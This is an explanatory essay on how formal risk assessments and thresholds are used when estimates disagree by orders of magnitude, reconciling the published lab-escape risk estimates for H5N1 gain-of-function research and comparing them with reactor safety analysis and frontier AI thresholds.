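# Deciding on dangerous research when risk assessments disagree by orders of magnitude

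## What a formal risk assessment is and how a threshold uses it

A formal risk assessment estimates how likely an activity is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and it includes the data and reasoning behind the estimate so that other people can check it. The method developed around nuclear power. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, by the 1960s officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to estimate how likely a reactor accident was and how many people it would kill. Regulators, research funders and companies now use these assessments for aircraft, rocket launches, pathogen research and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They often compare the result with a threshold, which is a limit set in advance above which the activity must stop or have additional safeguards.

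The procedure is simple with one estimate and one limit, but harder when estimates disagree. Suppose a funding agency refuses to support any laboratory whose chance of starting a pandemic exceeds one in a million per year. When a virology group applies, one team of competent assessors puts the chance at one in 10,000, a hundred times over the limit. Another team, working from much the same documents, puts it at one in a billion, a thousand times under the limit. The two estimates differ by five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The agency can ask both teams to keep arguing, but its grant round closes in the spring, and the group gets no funding while the decision is postponed. Published estimates for real influenza laboratories differ even more, by over six orders of magnitude.

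### Two ways to get a number

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Assessors have two basic ways to estimate likelihood.

One is to count. The assessor divides the number of past accidents by the exposure that produced them, measured in laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year) or reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The result is a base rate. With invented figures:

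- Fifty laboratories operate for 20 years each, which makes 1,000 laboratory-years.
- In that time two workers catch an infection from material they handle, a "laboratory-acquired infection".
- The base rate is 2 ÷ 1,000, or one infection per 500 laboratory-years.

A count has the advantage of including accidents whose causes nobody had thought of, but it cannot establish the rate if no accidents have occurred. If the 1,000 laboratory-years had produced no infections, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000, because a rate that high leaves an empty record roughly one time in twenty. Someone must also judge whose record applies. Kaplan and Garrick separate frequency, which is a measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of belief. One infection per 500 laboratory-years is a frequency, but applying it to a new laboratory with better barriers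 and vaccinated staff requires believing that the new laboratory resembles the old ones, which its director may well dispute.

Where accidents are too rare to count, assessors multiply. They break the accident into a chain of failures, find a probability for each link and multiply along the chain. This is probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. Again with invented figures:

- A pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years.
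- The main emergency pump then fails one time in 100, and so does the backup pump.
- The fuel overheats by this route once in 1,000 × 100 × 100 reactor-years, or once in ten million.

A real PRA contains many such chains. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the procedure. Analysts list the initiating events, such as the broken pipe, and draw an event tree for each one to trace how the plant responds. They use fault trees to find which combinations of broken parts would disable a whole system. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in the same outcome. For damage to the reactor's fuel, the sum is the core damage frequency, measured in severe fuel-damage accidents per reactor-year. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how it would affect people, and the uncertainty grows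 with each stage.

Multiplying probabilities can give accident rates too low for any record to confirm, but the result depends on the analyst having the links right. In the example, the figure of one in 10,000 for losing both pumps assumes that they fail independently. Suppose instead that they stand in the same basement, and that one time in 1,000 the broken pipe floods it and disables both. The chance of losing both pumps is then about 11 in 10,000, and the accident becomes eleven times more frequent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. When one event can disable several safeguards at once, an analyst cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities.

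In practice the two methods mix. Assessments of laboratory escapes usually start from a count of infections, then multiply it by the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic and by the number of deaths such a pandemic would cause.

### What probability times consequence hides

That last product, probability times consequence, is the usual short definition of risk, and is also called expected harm. It is convenient because it expresses every hazard as one figure in one unit. At a symposium in December 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch presented such figures for research on dangerous influenza viruses. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such research, answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Daniel Rozell, an engineer and scientist at Stony Brook University, thought Fouchier had a point about the form of the figures, even for someone who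 believed them. In *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, Rozell (2015) compared a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths with a 99.9% chance of one death. Both come to 0.999 expected deaths, although almost certainly nobody dies in the first case and somebody does in the second. Rozell calls the two situations ethically distinct, and they also require different policies.

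Kaplan and Garrick made the same objection in 1981. They described risk as probability *and* consequence, and proposed showing it as a curve that gives, for every number of deaths, the chance of at least that many. The curves for Rozell's two cases are very different, since one stays at 0.1% from 1 death to 999, while the other is 99.9% at one death and zero beyond that.

The product is still useful because a decision-maker must weigh a small chance of disaster against a likelier benefit. Dividing the expected benefit by the harm an accident would do gives the break-even probability, at which expected harm equals expected benefit. If a project would save ten lives a year on average and an accident would kill a million people, break-even is one accident in 100,000 years. The funding agency's two estimates also fall on either side of that rate. This calculation assumes that a million deaths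 in one event are exactly as bad as a million separate deaths, an assumption that Rozell's example casts doubt on.

### Inputs, model error and values

Competent people arrive at different figures for reasons that call for different remedies.

The most familiar kind of uncertainty is about inputs. Nobody knows exactly how often the emergency pump fails, so the analyst gives a range, and a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from it. The result is a spread of possible rates. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the NRC's manual on the subject, calls this parameter uncertainty, and more data will usually reduce it.

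Model error is the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong, for example because it omits a route to the accident, treats the pumps as independent when they share a basement, or contains an arithmetic error. Widening the range for the pump's failure rate would not reveal such errors. Drouin and colleagues recommend rerunning the calculation under rival assumptions where experts know they disagree, and relying on safety margins to protect against accident routes that nobody has recognised.

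How much can model error matter? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer with a short piece of probability theory. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the assessment's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An assessment gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. A reader who finds the argument very solid might still allow one chance in 1,000 that it is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. That possibility adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times higher than the assessors' figure. In the funding agency's case, this would push the reassuring estimate just over the limit. Both one-in-1,000 figures are illustrative guesses, so the agency cannot use the formula to find the true risk. The formula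 does show that a very low estimate deserves no more confidence than the argument behind it. The same correction affects high estimates much less, and would leave a figure of one in 10,000 almost unchanged.

People who accept the same facts can still disagree about values. At the 2014 symposium, whose proceedings appeared as the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff pointed out that even defining "risk of death" requires a choice. An analyst may count deaths or years of life lost, and may give extra weight to the young or to people who never agreed to bear the risk. Rozell gives an example from the same meeting, where critics and supporters of the experiments both accepted that scientists could not yet predict a virus's behavior from its genes. Critics concluded that the experiments had little practical use,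 while supporters saw this as the reason to continue them.

More accident records would not settle that argument, and neither would pooling, which combines several probability estimates into one by a stated rule. Pooling can help when assessors disagree about a probability, but not when they disagree about what the probability is for.

### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold limits some quantity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three such quantities, and the distinction also applies outside AI.

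A risk threshold directly limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, British safety law requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

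These limits can be compared only when they use the same units and cover the same dangers. An aircraft that flew around the clock at the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would reach about one in 114,000 per year, which is about nine times a limit of one in a million per year. US launch regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The overall standard stayed about the same, but anyone who checked debris alone against the new limit would allow about three times as much risk from debris as the old limit did.

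A capability threshold limits what a source of danger can do. Kaplan and Garrick call that source the hazard and distinguish it from risk, which also depends on the safeguards around it. In AI, the threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Testers often express that ability as uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than without it. A 2017 US framework, quoted in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, similarly picked out pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent". It set no number for either, so reviewers could disagree about what "likely" and "highly" meant.

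A proxy threshold limits something easy to measure that tends to accompany danger. For AI this is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and US rules, since withdrawn, used 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Compute becomes a less reliable proxy for danger over time because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires.

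The quantities that are easiest to measure are the least directly related to harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and measured capabilities to decide when safeguards are needed. They consider risk thresholds the right standard in principle, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide anything alone, so for now risk thresholds should mainly help developers set capability thresholds. They also warn that a strict risk limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Capability measurements are themselves less reliable than they sound. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows that a model's measured ability rises with the computing power that testers let it use.

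Whichever quantity it limits, a threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no, so the size of a disagreement doesn't determine whether it affects the decision. If the funding agency's limit were one in 1,000, both of its estimates would pass, even though they are five orders of magnitude apart. Estimates that differ only by a factor of two can fall on opposite sides of a limit. A middle band like the British one makes the cutoff less abrupt, but that band is only two orders of magnitude wide, so when estimates are five orders apart, one can fall above it and the other below.

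Thresholds, like risk estimates, depend on human judgment. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances accept one such accident in a million years, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels reject anything more frequent than one in a billion years. A calculated rate of one in 100 million years is therefore acceptable under the British rules but ten times the Swiss limit. When an assessment produces a range of values, regulators must also choose which number to compare with the threshold. Many US nuclear guidelines use the mean, which the highest values in the range pull upward. An official with two conflicting assessments still needs a decision rule, because neither the threshold nor the choice of number determines which assessment to believe.

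### The three cases

In September 2011 Fouchier announced that his group in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, here meaning work expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. Supporters hope such research will help them anticipate natural pandemics, while critics fear that an infected laboratory worker will start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for it in 2014, paid for a risk-benefit analysis of more than 1,000 pages, and lifted the pause in 2017. Rozell (2020) reports in *Dangerous Science* that experts still disagreed at the end of this process about how useful and how dangerous the research was.

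*Reactor accidents.* Nuclear engineers have calculated accident rates since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and regulators have built the results into their rules. Reactors have also run long enough, and had enough severe accidents, that anyone can compare the calculations with what happened. Neither of the other two cases allows such a direct check.

*Frontier AI models* are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published capability thresholds for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Assessors can test a model's abilities before its release. But to turn the test results into a probability of harm, they have few past incidents to count and no agreed sequence of failures whose probabilities they could multiply.

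## Comparing lab-escape estimates factor by factor

Between 2012 and 2019, people on both sides of the bird flu dispute published estimates of how likely an altered virus was to escape from a laboratory. They include an 80% chance of an escape from at least one of 42 laboratories over 13 years, a worst-case 27% chance of a pandemic caused by ten laboratories over ten years, and a 0.1% chance of a pandemic from one laboratory in one year. Another estimate is an average wait of 33 billion years at a single facility in Rotterdam. These figures can't be ranked as they stand because they cover different events, numbers of laboratories and periods. Rozell complained in 2015 that such inconsistent units made it nearly impossible to compare the assessments. Converting the figures to common units takes only arithmetic and removes some of the apparent disagreement.

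### One event and one unit

For a laboratory accident to cause a pandemic, a worker must catch the virus, carry it out of the building and infect other people, and health authorities must then fail to contain the outbreak. Some authors calculate only the first part of this sequence. Their "escape" or "community release" usually means that an infected worker has gone home without anyone noticing the infection, and that worker may infect nobody. A reader must multiply an escape figure by the chance that an escape becomes a pandemic before comparing it with a pandemic figure.

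Numbers of laboratories and years need a formula. If each laboratory has a probability p of an escape per year, the probability E of at least one escape from N laboratories in Y years is

E = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × Y).

Here 1 − p is the chance that one laboratory goes a year without an escape, and the exponent is the number of laboratory-years. The formula assumes that all the laboratories are equally safe and that their accidents are independent. Solving the formula for p converts an estimate for a whole field over a decade into an estimate for one laboratory-year.

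Rozell and Undark give different figures for a 2012 estimate by Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and Edward Sylvester of Arizona State University. Rozell reports an 80% chance of an escape in 13 years, and Undark reports about 50% in five and a half years. Both figures follow from the same assumption of a 0.3% chance of an escape per laboratory per year at 42 laboratories. Klotz now calls the 2012 results out of date.

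Some authors give a rate per worker, which a reader can multiply by the number of workers. Others give a return period, or average wait, which is 1 divided by the yearly probability. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (2015), Klotz objected that nobody can tell what such a wait means, and calculated that the event has about a 63% chance of happening within one return period. Return periods are also easy to miscalculate. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015), Klotz calculated a 1.8 in 100,000 chance that ten laboratories would start a pandemic over ten years, and inverted it to get a wait of 55,600 years. Because that probability covers ten years, the wait should be 556,000 years.

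### The published estimates

Most of the estimates start from reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects on accidents with "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to handle. Between 2004 and 2010, the CDC recorded four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four grades of containment. Registered laboratories operated for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years in that period. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) therefore put the yearly chance of an escape from one laboratory at 4 ÷ 2,044, or 0.2%. They noted that this is too low for level 3, because the 2,044 includes laboratories at levels 2 and 4. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years is 18%. They estimated that an infected worker would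 have a 1% to 30% chance of starting a pandemic.

Klotz and Sylvester's worst case, a 27% chance of a pandemic, needs more caution. It uses an escape rate of 2.4% per year, which they derived from a government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. That assessment concerned the escape of foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock virus, rather than a worker catching flu. The Department of Homeland Security later cut its own 50-year figure for the building from over 70% to 0.11%, but a National Research Council committee rejected the new figure because it relied on unsupported, overly optimistic rates of human error. The 27% also contains an arithmetic mistake. Klotz and Sylvester multiplied a 91% chance of at least one escape by a 30% chance that an escape causes a pandemic. This allows for only one escape, but at 2.4% per year, ten laboratories would average 2.4 escapes in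 a decade. Multiplying 2.4% by 30% before combining the 100 laboratory-years gives a 51% chance of a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a public health specialist then at the UPMC Center for Health Security, used the same 0.2% in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance of global spread to get a pandemic probability of 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory-year, and rounded the upper figure to 0.1%. They first printed a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion, which Rozell repeated, but an erratum corrected it to 20 million to 1.6 billion. The corrected range matches their inputs, which assume that 24% to 38% of seven billion people are infected and that 1% to 60% of those infected die. Multiplying the pandemic probability by the corrected death toll gives about 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths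 per laboratory-year.

Klotz (2019) later counted at least 14 institutions that had made bird flu viruses able to spread through the air between mammals. He estimated the chance of at least one community release in five years, whether or not it led to a pandemic, at 16% to 21% using federal select-agent data and at 68% to 87% using incident reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that wrote the US government's risk-benefit analysis, avoided an absolute figure as far as it could. Casagrande, who led the work, described it in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016) as a measure of how risk changes when laboratories study altered strains instead of wild ones. His team knew of no infection in any laboratory that studied influenza or coronaviruses, and had little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. It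 reasoned that workers overfill a tube or slip with scissors equally often whatever the pathogen, so the unknown error rate, which an absolute estimate would need, cancels out when two pathogens are compared.

Gryphon's draft of December 2015 did include one illustration, which Klotz quotes in his commentary. If three unreported infections had occurred in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, those laboratories together could start a pandemic once in 750 to 5,000 years. The three infections were a guess, although three in 2,000 laboratory-years is about the highest rate consistent with a record of no infections over that many laboratory-years. Most of the laboratories worked on seasonal flu, so the result does not describe enhanced bird flu. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives Gryphon's range as 0.002% to 0.1% per year for a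 pandemic from US accidents with potential pandemic pathogens. The passage that Klotz quotes works out at 0.02% to 0.13% per year. The upper ends nearly agree, but the lower ends differ by a factor of ten, and the two ranges may not come from the same calculation.

In January 2015, Fouchier replied to Lipsitch and Inglesby in the journal *mBio* with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He calculated that his facility at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam would have less than one infection in a million years, and an infection that then spread less than once in 33 billion years. He called this second event "onward transmission", but he calculated its rate by reducing Lipsitch and Inglesby's chance of global spread, so it belongs with the pandemic figures.

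| Estimate | As published | Infections or escapes per million laboratory-years | Pandemics per million laboratory-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2012, as given by Rozell | 80% chance of an escape; 42 laboratories, 13 years | 3,000 | Not given |
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2014 | 18% chance of an escape; 10 laboratories, 10 years | 2,000 | 20 to 600 |
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2014, worst case | 27% chance of a pandemic; 10 laboratories, 10 years | 24,000 | 7,200 |
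| Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014 | 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic; one laboratory, one year | 2,000 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Fouchier, 2015 | Spread less than once in 33 billion years; one laboratory | 1 | 0.0000025 to 0.00003 |
| Gryphon's draft, 2015, as quoted by Klotz | A pandemic once in 750 to 5,000 years; 100 laboratories | 1,500 (assumed) | 2 to 13 |
| Klotz, 2019 | 16% to 21%, or 68% to 87%, chance of a release; 14 institutions, 5 years | 2,500 to 3,400, or 16,000 to 29,000 | Not given |

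Apart from Fouchier's, the infection and escape rates lie within a factor of 20 of each other. Gryphon's pandemic figure is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's mostly because Gryphon gives each infection about a 0.4% chance of starting a pandemic, while they give it 5% to 60%. Gryphon got 0.4% by multiplying a 2% chance of a local outbreak by a 20% chance that the outbreak goes global. Including the local outbreak seems legitimate, since a pandemic that begins with one person still has to pass through one, although Klotz wanted to drop the 2% because one infected researcher can seed a pandemic directly. The 2% itself is doubtful for a virus that nobody has been exposed to, because it is a figure for seasonal flu, to which many people have some immunity.

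### Where a factor of 40 million comes from

At the upper end of their range, Lipsitch and Inglesby multiply 0.2% by 60% and get about one pandemic in 850 laboratory-years. Fouchier's estimate is at most 3 in 100 billion per laboratory-year, about 40 million times lower, although he starts with the same CDC record and the same 5% to 60% range. He reaches the lower figure in eight steps, each of which divides the risk by some number.

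| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people have access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Staff counts |
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | 4 | CDC infection record |
| Better containment, training and equipment | 10 | Assumption |
| Staff vaccinated against the virus | 2.9 | 65% vaccine efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy in earlier studies |
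| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing treatment and vaccine studies |
| Quarantine of exposed workers | 100 | Assumption, from the number of contacts |
| Virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumption, citing ferret experiments |

The first five steps concern the infection rate and multiply to about 2,000. The last three concern onward spread and multiply to 20,000.

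Only one of the eight numbers, the 4, comes from a dispute over what the infection record shows. Three round numbers that Fouchier assumed (10, 100 and 100) multiply to 100,000, and the remaining four contribute about 100 between them. If both sides accepted the same count of viral infections, the gap of 7.6 orders of magnitude would shrink by only about 0.6, so more accident data of the kind they argued about would barely narrow it. Evidence on how well the safeguards work, and in particular on whether anyone notices when they fail, would narrow it.

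### Replies on the infection rate

Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, published the same day, went through the chain in order. Fouchier had argued that since no viral infections occurred in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate must be below one in 2,044. But by what statisticians call the rule of three, a record of n laboratory-years with no infections is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3/n, as in the earlier example of 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, the chance of seeing no infections is (1 − 3/n)^n, which is close to e^(−3), or 5%.

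For 2,044 laboratory-years the limit is 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. His factor of 4 therefore shrinks to about 1.3. Even 1.3 is generous, because he removed bacterial infections from the count but kept bacterial laboratories in the 2,044 laboratory-years. If half of those laboratory-years involved viruses, the limit would be 0.29%, higher than the original 0.2%.

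The record does give Fouchier some support. The CDC received reports of 11 infections at all containment levels, and none was viral. If viruses had accounted for a quarter of the exposure and infected workers as readily as bacteria, the chance that all 11 infections were non-viral would have been only about 4%. But nobody has published what share of the work involved viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby also listed China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom as places where accidental infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories, and added that laboratories everywhere under-report infections.

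The staff adjustment depends on who counts as a worker. The CDC figure covers everyone approved to enter, including people who rarely do. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred a record from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which logged three infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work between 1982 and 2003. That is about 1% per full-time worker-year, or about 165 times the CDC rate per approved person. At that rate, ten full-time workers would have an infection about once a decade. Fouchier considers the more recent CDC reports a better guide to current practice. That is reasonable, but improved practice is unlikely to explain all of a 165-fold difference between rates that count workers differently.

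Fouchier's factor of 10 for better containment reflects actual safety measures. Ordinary level 3 laboratories use open-fronted cabinets, while staff in Rotterdam handle the virus through gloves fixed to airtight boxes kept at negative pressure. Experienced people work in pairs with the animals, and American and Dutch inspectors visit. Fouchier admitted that nobody knew how much each measure helped and wrote that he assumed "at least a factor of 10". Lipsitch and Inglesby called the number arbitrary, agreed that the measures deserved some credit, and left the amount to impartial assessors. A factor of 10 may understate the protection against accidents inside the boxes.

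The boxes do not protect against accidents elsewhere. In three incidents at the CDC that became public in 2014, staff took material out of level 3 containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. In two of them, staff thought that anthrax and Ebola samples had been inactivated, and in the third they did not know that a flu sample contained dangerous bird flu. This put people at risk in other laboratories, where nobody had prepared for the pathogen. Fouchier replied that no infections followed, and he is right that these incidents do not belong in an infection count. But they show that a pathogen can bypass every safeguard on his list. If such mix-ups caused only one in 1,000 of the infections in the general record, then at a 60% chance of spread they alone would produce 1.2 pandemics per million laboratory-years, which is 40,000 times Fouchier's total for all routes.

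Lipsitch and Inglesby thought Fouchier had counted the benefits of vaccines and drugs twice. Workers who handle select agents are often vaccinated already and receive prompt treatment after a suspected exposure. The 0.2% is therefore largely the rate of infection despite these protections, and dividing it by 2.9 and by 5 counts them again. Fouchier's best argument is that his staff are unusually well protected. Their antibody levels averaged 987 on a scale where doctors accept 40 as protective against seasonal flu, so the general record may understate how well vaccination protects them. This argument applies only to strains with a matching vaccine, and some of the viruses in these experiments had none.

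### Replies on onward spread

Estimates of the chance that one infected worker starts an epidemic come largely from simulation. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) models the Netherlands, assigning every simulated person a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. Each run begins with one infected laboratory worker. The main variable is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If the authorities do not respond, the worker starts an epidemic in about 25% of runs when the reproduction number is 1.1 and in more than 80% when it is above 2.

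The model then adds a strong response, in which authorities close the laboratory, quarantine its workers' households, trace contacts, and shut 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. This keeps the chance of an epidemic below 10% as long as the reproduction number stays under 1.5. In that range, nearly all the remaining failures are outbreaks that nobody detected in time. For more contagious viruses, an escape goes entirely undetected in up to 5% of runs if the authorities find 60% of infected close contacts, and in up to 15% if they find 40%. An escape from a laboratory in rural Wales is three to five times less likely to start an epidemic than an escape from one in London.

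Lipsitch and Inglesby took a 10% to 20% chance of uncontrolled spread from this work and used simpler models to widen the range to 5% to 60%. The 11 infections reported to the CDC provide only a weak check on these estimates. None spread to anyone else, but that is consistent with a chance of spread as high as 24%, and none involved a flu virus.

Fouchier's first reduction at this stage is for shedding. He assumed that a vaccinated worker on antiviral drugs would release a hundredth of the usual amount of virus and be a hundredth as likely to pass it on. Lipsitch and Inglesby looked for direct evidence on infectiousness. Clinical data suggested that the drug reduces infectiousness about fivefold. Studies of vaccination showed no clear effect, with a best guess of a 1.7-fold reduction. They concluded that the two together probably reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, and only if someone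 notices the infection in time and the drug works against the altered strain. Replacing 100 with that range makes Fouchier's estimate 12 to 20 times higher.

For quarantine, he reasoned that an adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, while a quarantined worker meets one partner or nobody, so the risk falls a hundredfold. This assumes that a partner at home is no more exposed than a stranger in a shop. In the simulation by Merler and colleagues, 30% of transmission occurs within households. On that figure, confining a worker at home with an unprotected partner would prevent about 70% of onward infections, roughly a threefold reduction. Confining the partner too would reduce them much further. Applying a separate factor for quarantine also counts some of its effect twice, because the simulation already includes quarantine for the escapes that authorities detect.

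Fouchier's last factor, for a virus adapted to ferrets and not to people, is only 2. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that scientists had justified the ferret experiments as a guide to what might spread among humans, and that Fouchier had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Later evidence partly supports that justification. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) compared 240 estimates and found that spread among ferrets explained 66% of the variation between flu subtypes in spread among people. But Fouchier's factor may also be too small, because if adaptation to ferrets brought the reproduction number in humans below 1, the virus could not sustain an epidemic and the right factor would be far larger than 2. Nobody could know whether this was true of a given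 strain before making it.

The factor of 40 million leaves out a separate disagreement about the death toll. The 60% fatality rate comes from confirmed human cases of ordinary H5N1, and Fouchier argued that doctors miss mild cases. He also pointed out that none of the six ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air died. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that six survivors are compatible with a fatality rate of up to 46%.

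### Safeguards that fail together

Fouchier multiplied his factors as if the safeguards were independent, but three of the factors depend on someone noticing the exposure. Unless that happens, the worker won't take antiviral drugs, shed less virus because of them or go into quarantine. A missed exposure is therefore a common-cause failure, like the flood that disables both reactor pumps.

Suppose that 5% of exposures go unnoticed. For those, the factor of 5 for antiviral drugs and the factor of 100 for quarantine no longer apply. The factor of 100 for reduced shedding covers drugs and vaccination together, so if vaccination alone contributes a factor of 1.7, the lack of drugs raises the risk by a further factor of about 59. A missed exposure is then 5 × 59 × 100, or roughly 29,000, times as dangerous as a noticed one. With 5% of exposures missed, Fouchier's result rises nearly 1,500-fold,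 from 3 in 100 billion to about one in 23 million per laboratory-year. The increase depends on how much of the reduced shedding comes from the vaccine. If vaccination alone gave the full hundredfold reduction, the result would rise only about 26-fold.

It is unclear whether 5% is a reasonable figure. Fouchier thought exposures were unlikely to go unnoticed because his staff monitor the equipment electronically and inspect it by eye. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review in which investigators could find no direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections, which suggests that the share of exposures that go unnoticed is much higher in ordinary laboratories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) argues that mechanical safeguards cannot eliminate workers' errors, though reliable data on those errors are scarce.

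The same method can show what the estimate would be if most of the replies are correct. This calculation again starts from 0.2% × 60% and accepts Fouchier's adjustments for staff numbers, better containment and lower transmissibility. It uses 1.3 for the absence of viral infections and drops the vaccine and drug factors as already counted. For noticed exposures, it keeps the factor for quarantine at 100 but sets the one for reduced infectiousness at 8. If 5% of exposures go unnoticed, the chance of a pandemic is about one in 1.5 million per laboratory-year. If half go unnoticed, it is about one in 150,000. These figures are illustrations and leave out accidents in other laboratories, but they are between 180 and 1,800 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate and more than 20,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Fouchier's safeguards could reduce the risk substantially, but by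 far less than a factor of 40 million.

### One facility or a whole field

Fouchier argued that general accident records do not describe his laboratory. He objected that they mix bacteria with viruses and ordinary cabinets with sealed ones, and that a safety officer would never assess a planned experiment that way. He is right that a regulator who ignored his precautions would overstate the risk, but the laboratories he wanted to compare himself with have too short a record to replace the general one. He cited a decade of flu transmission studies without a known infection. If seven laboratories worked for all ten years, then by the rule of three the infection rate could still be as high as 4% per laboratory-year, about 20 times the CDC figure. Showing from accident records alone that the rate is below one infection per million laboratory-years would take three million laboratory-years without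 an infection.

In his *mBio* comment of April 2015, Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year. For 30 laboratories over ten years, that rate gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. He then assumed a 10% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic and a toll of 140 million deaths. The expected toll was 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He doubted that any ethics board would approve a study on people with that many expected deaths.

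Fouchier (2015) replied in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, all of them with rigorous safety practices. He also objected that Klotz gave no reason for putting the chance of onward spread at 10%, when Fouchier's own figure was about one in 100,000. The disagreement over spread accounts for nearly all the difference. Fouchier's figure reduces Klotz's 4,200 expected deaths to 0.42, while reducing 30 laboratories to seven changes the total only about fourfold. Klotz (2015) complained in *Detailed response to Fouchier's criticism of my mBio comments* that Fouchier had never addressed the fatality calculation itself.

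In the same reply, Fouchier accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's objections but did not revise his total. He agreed that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. But he thought the lack of vaccines raised the risk only modestly, and he pointed to security measures that he could not describe in public.

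He had also argued that nature is far more likely than a laboratory to cause the next pandemic, since natural flu pandemics have occurred roughly every 30 years. That comparison depends on his own estimate of the laboratory risk. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure, the 14 institutions that Klotz counted in 2019 would together have a 1.7% chance per year of starting a pandemic, about half the natural rate.

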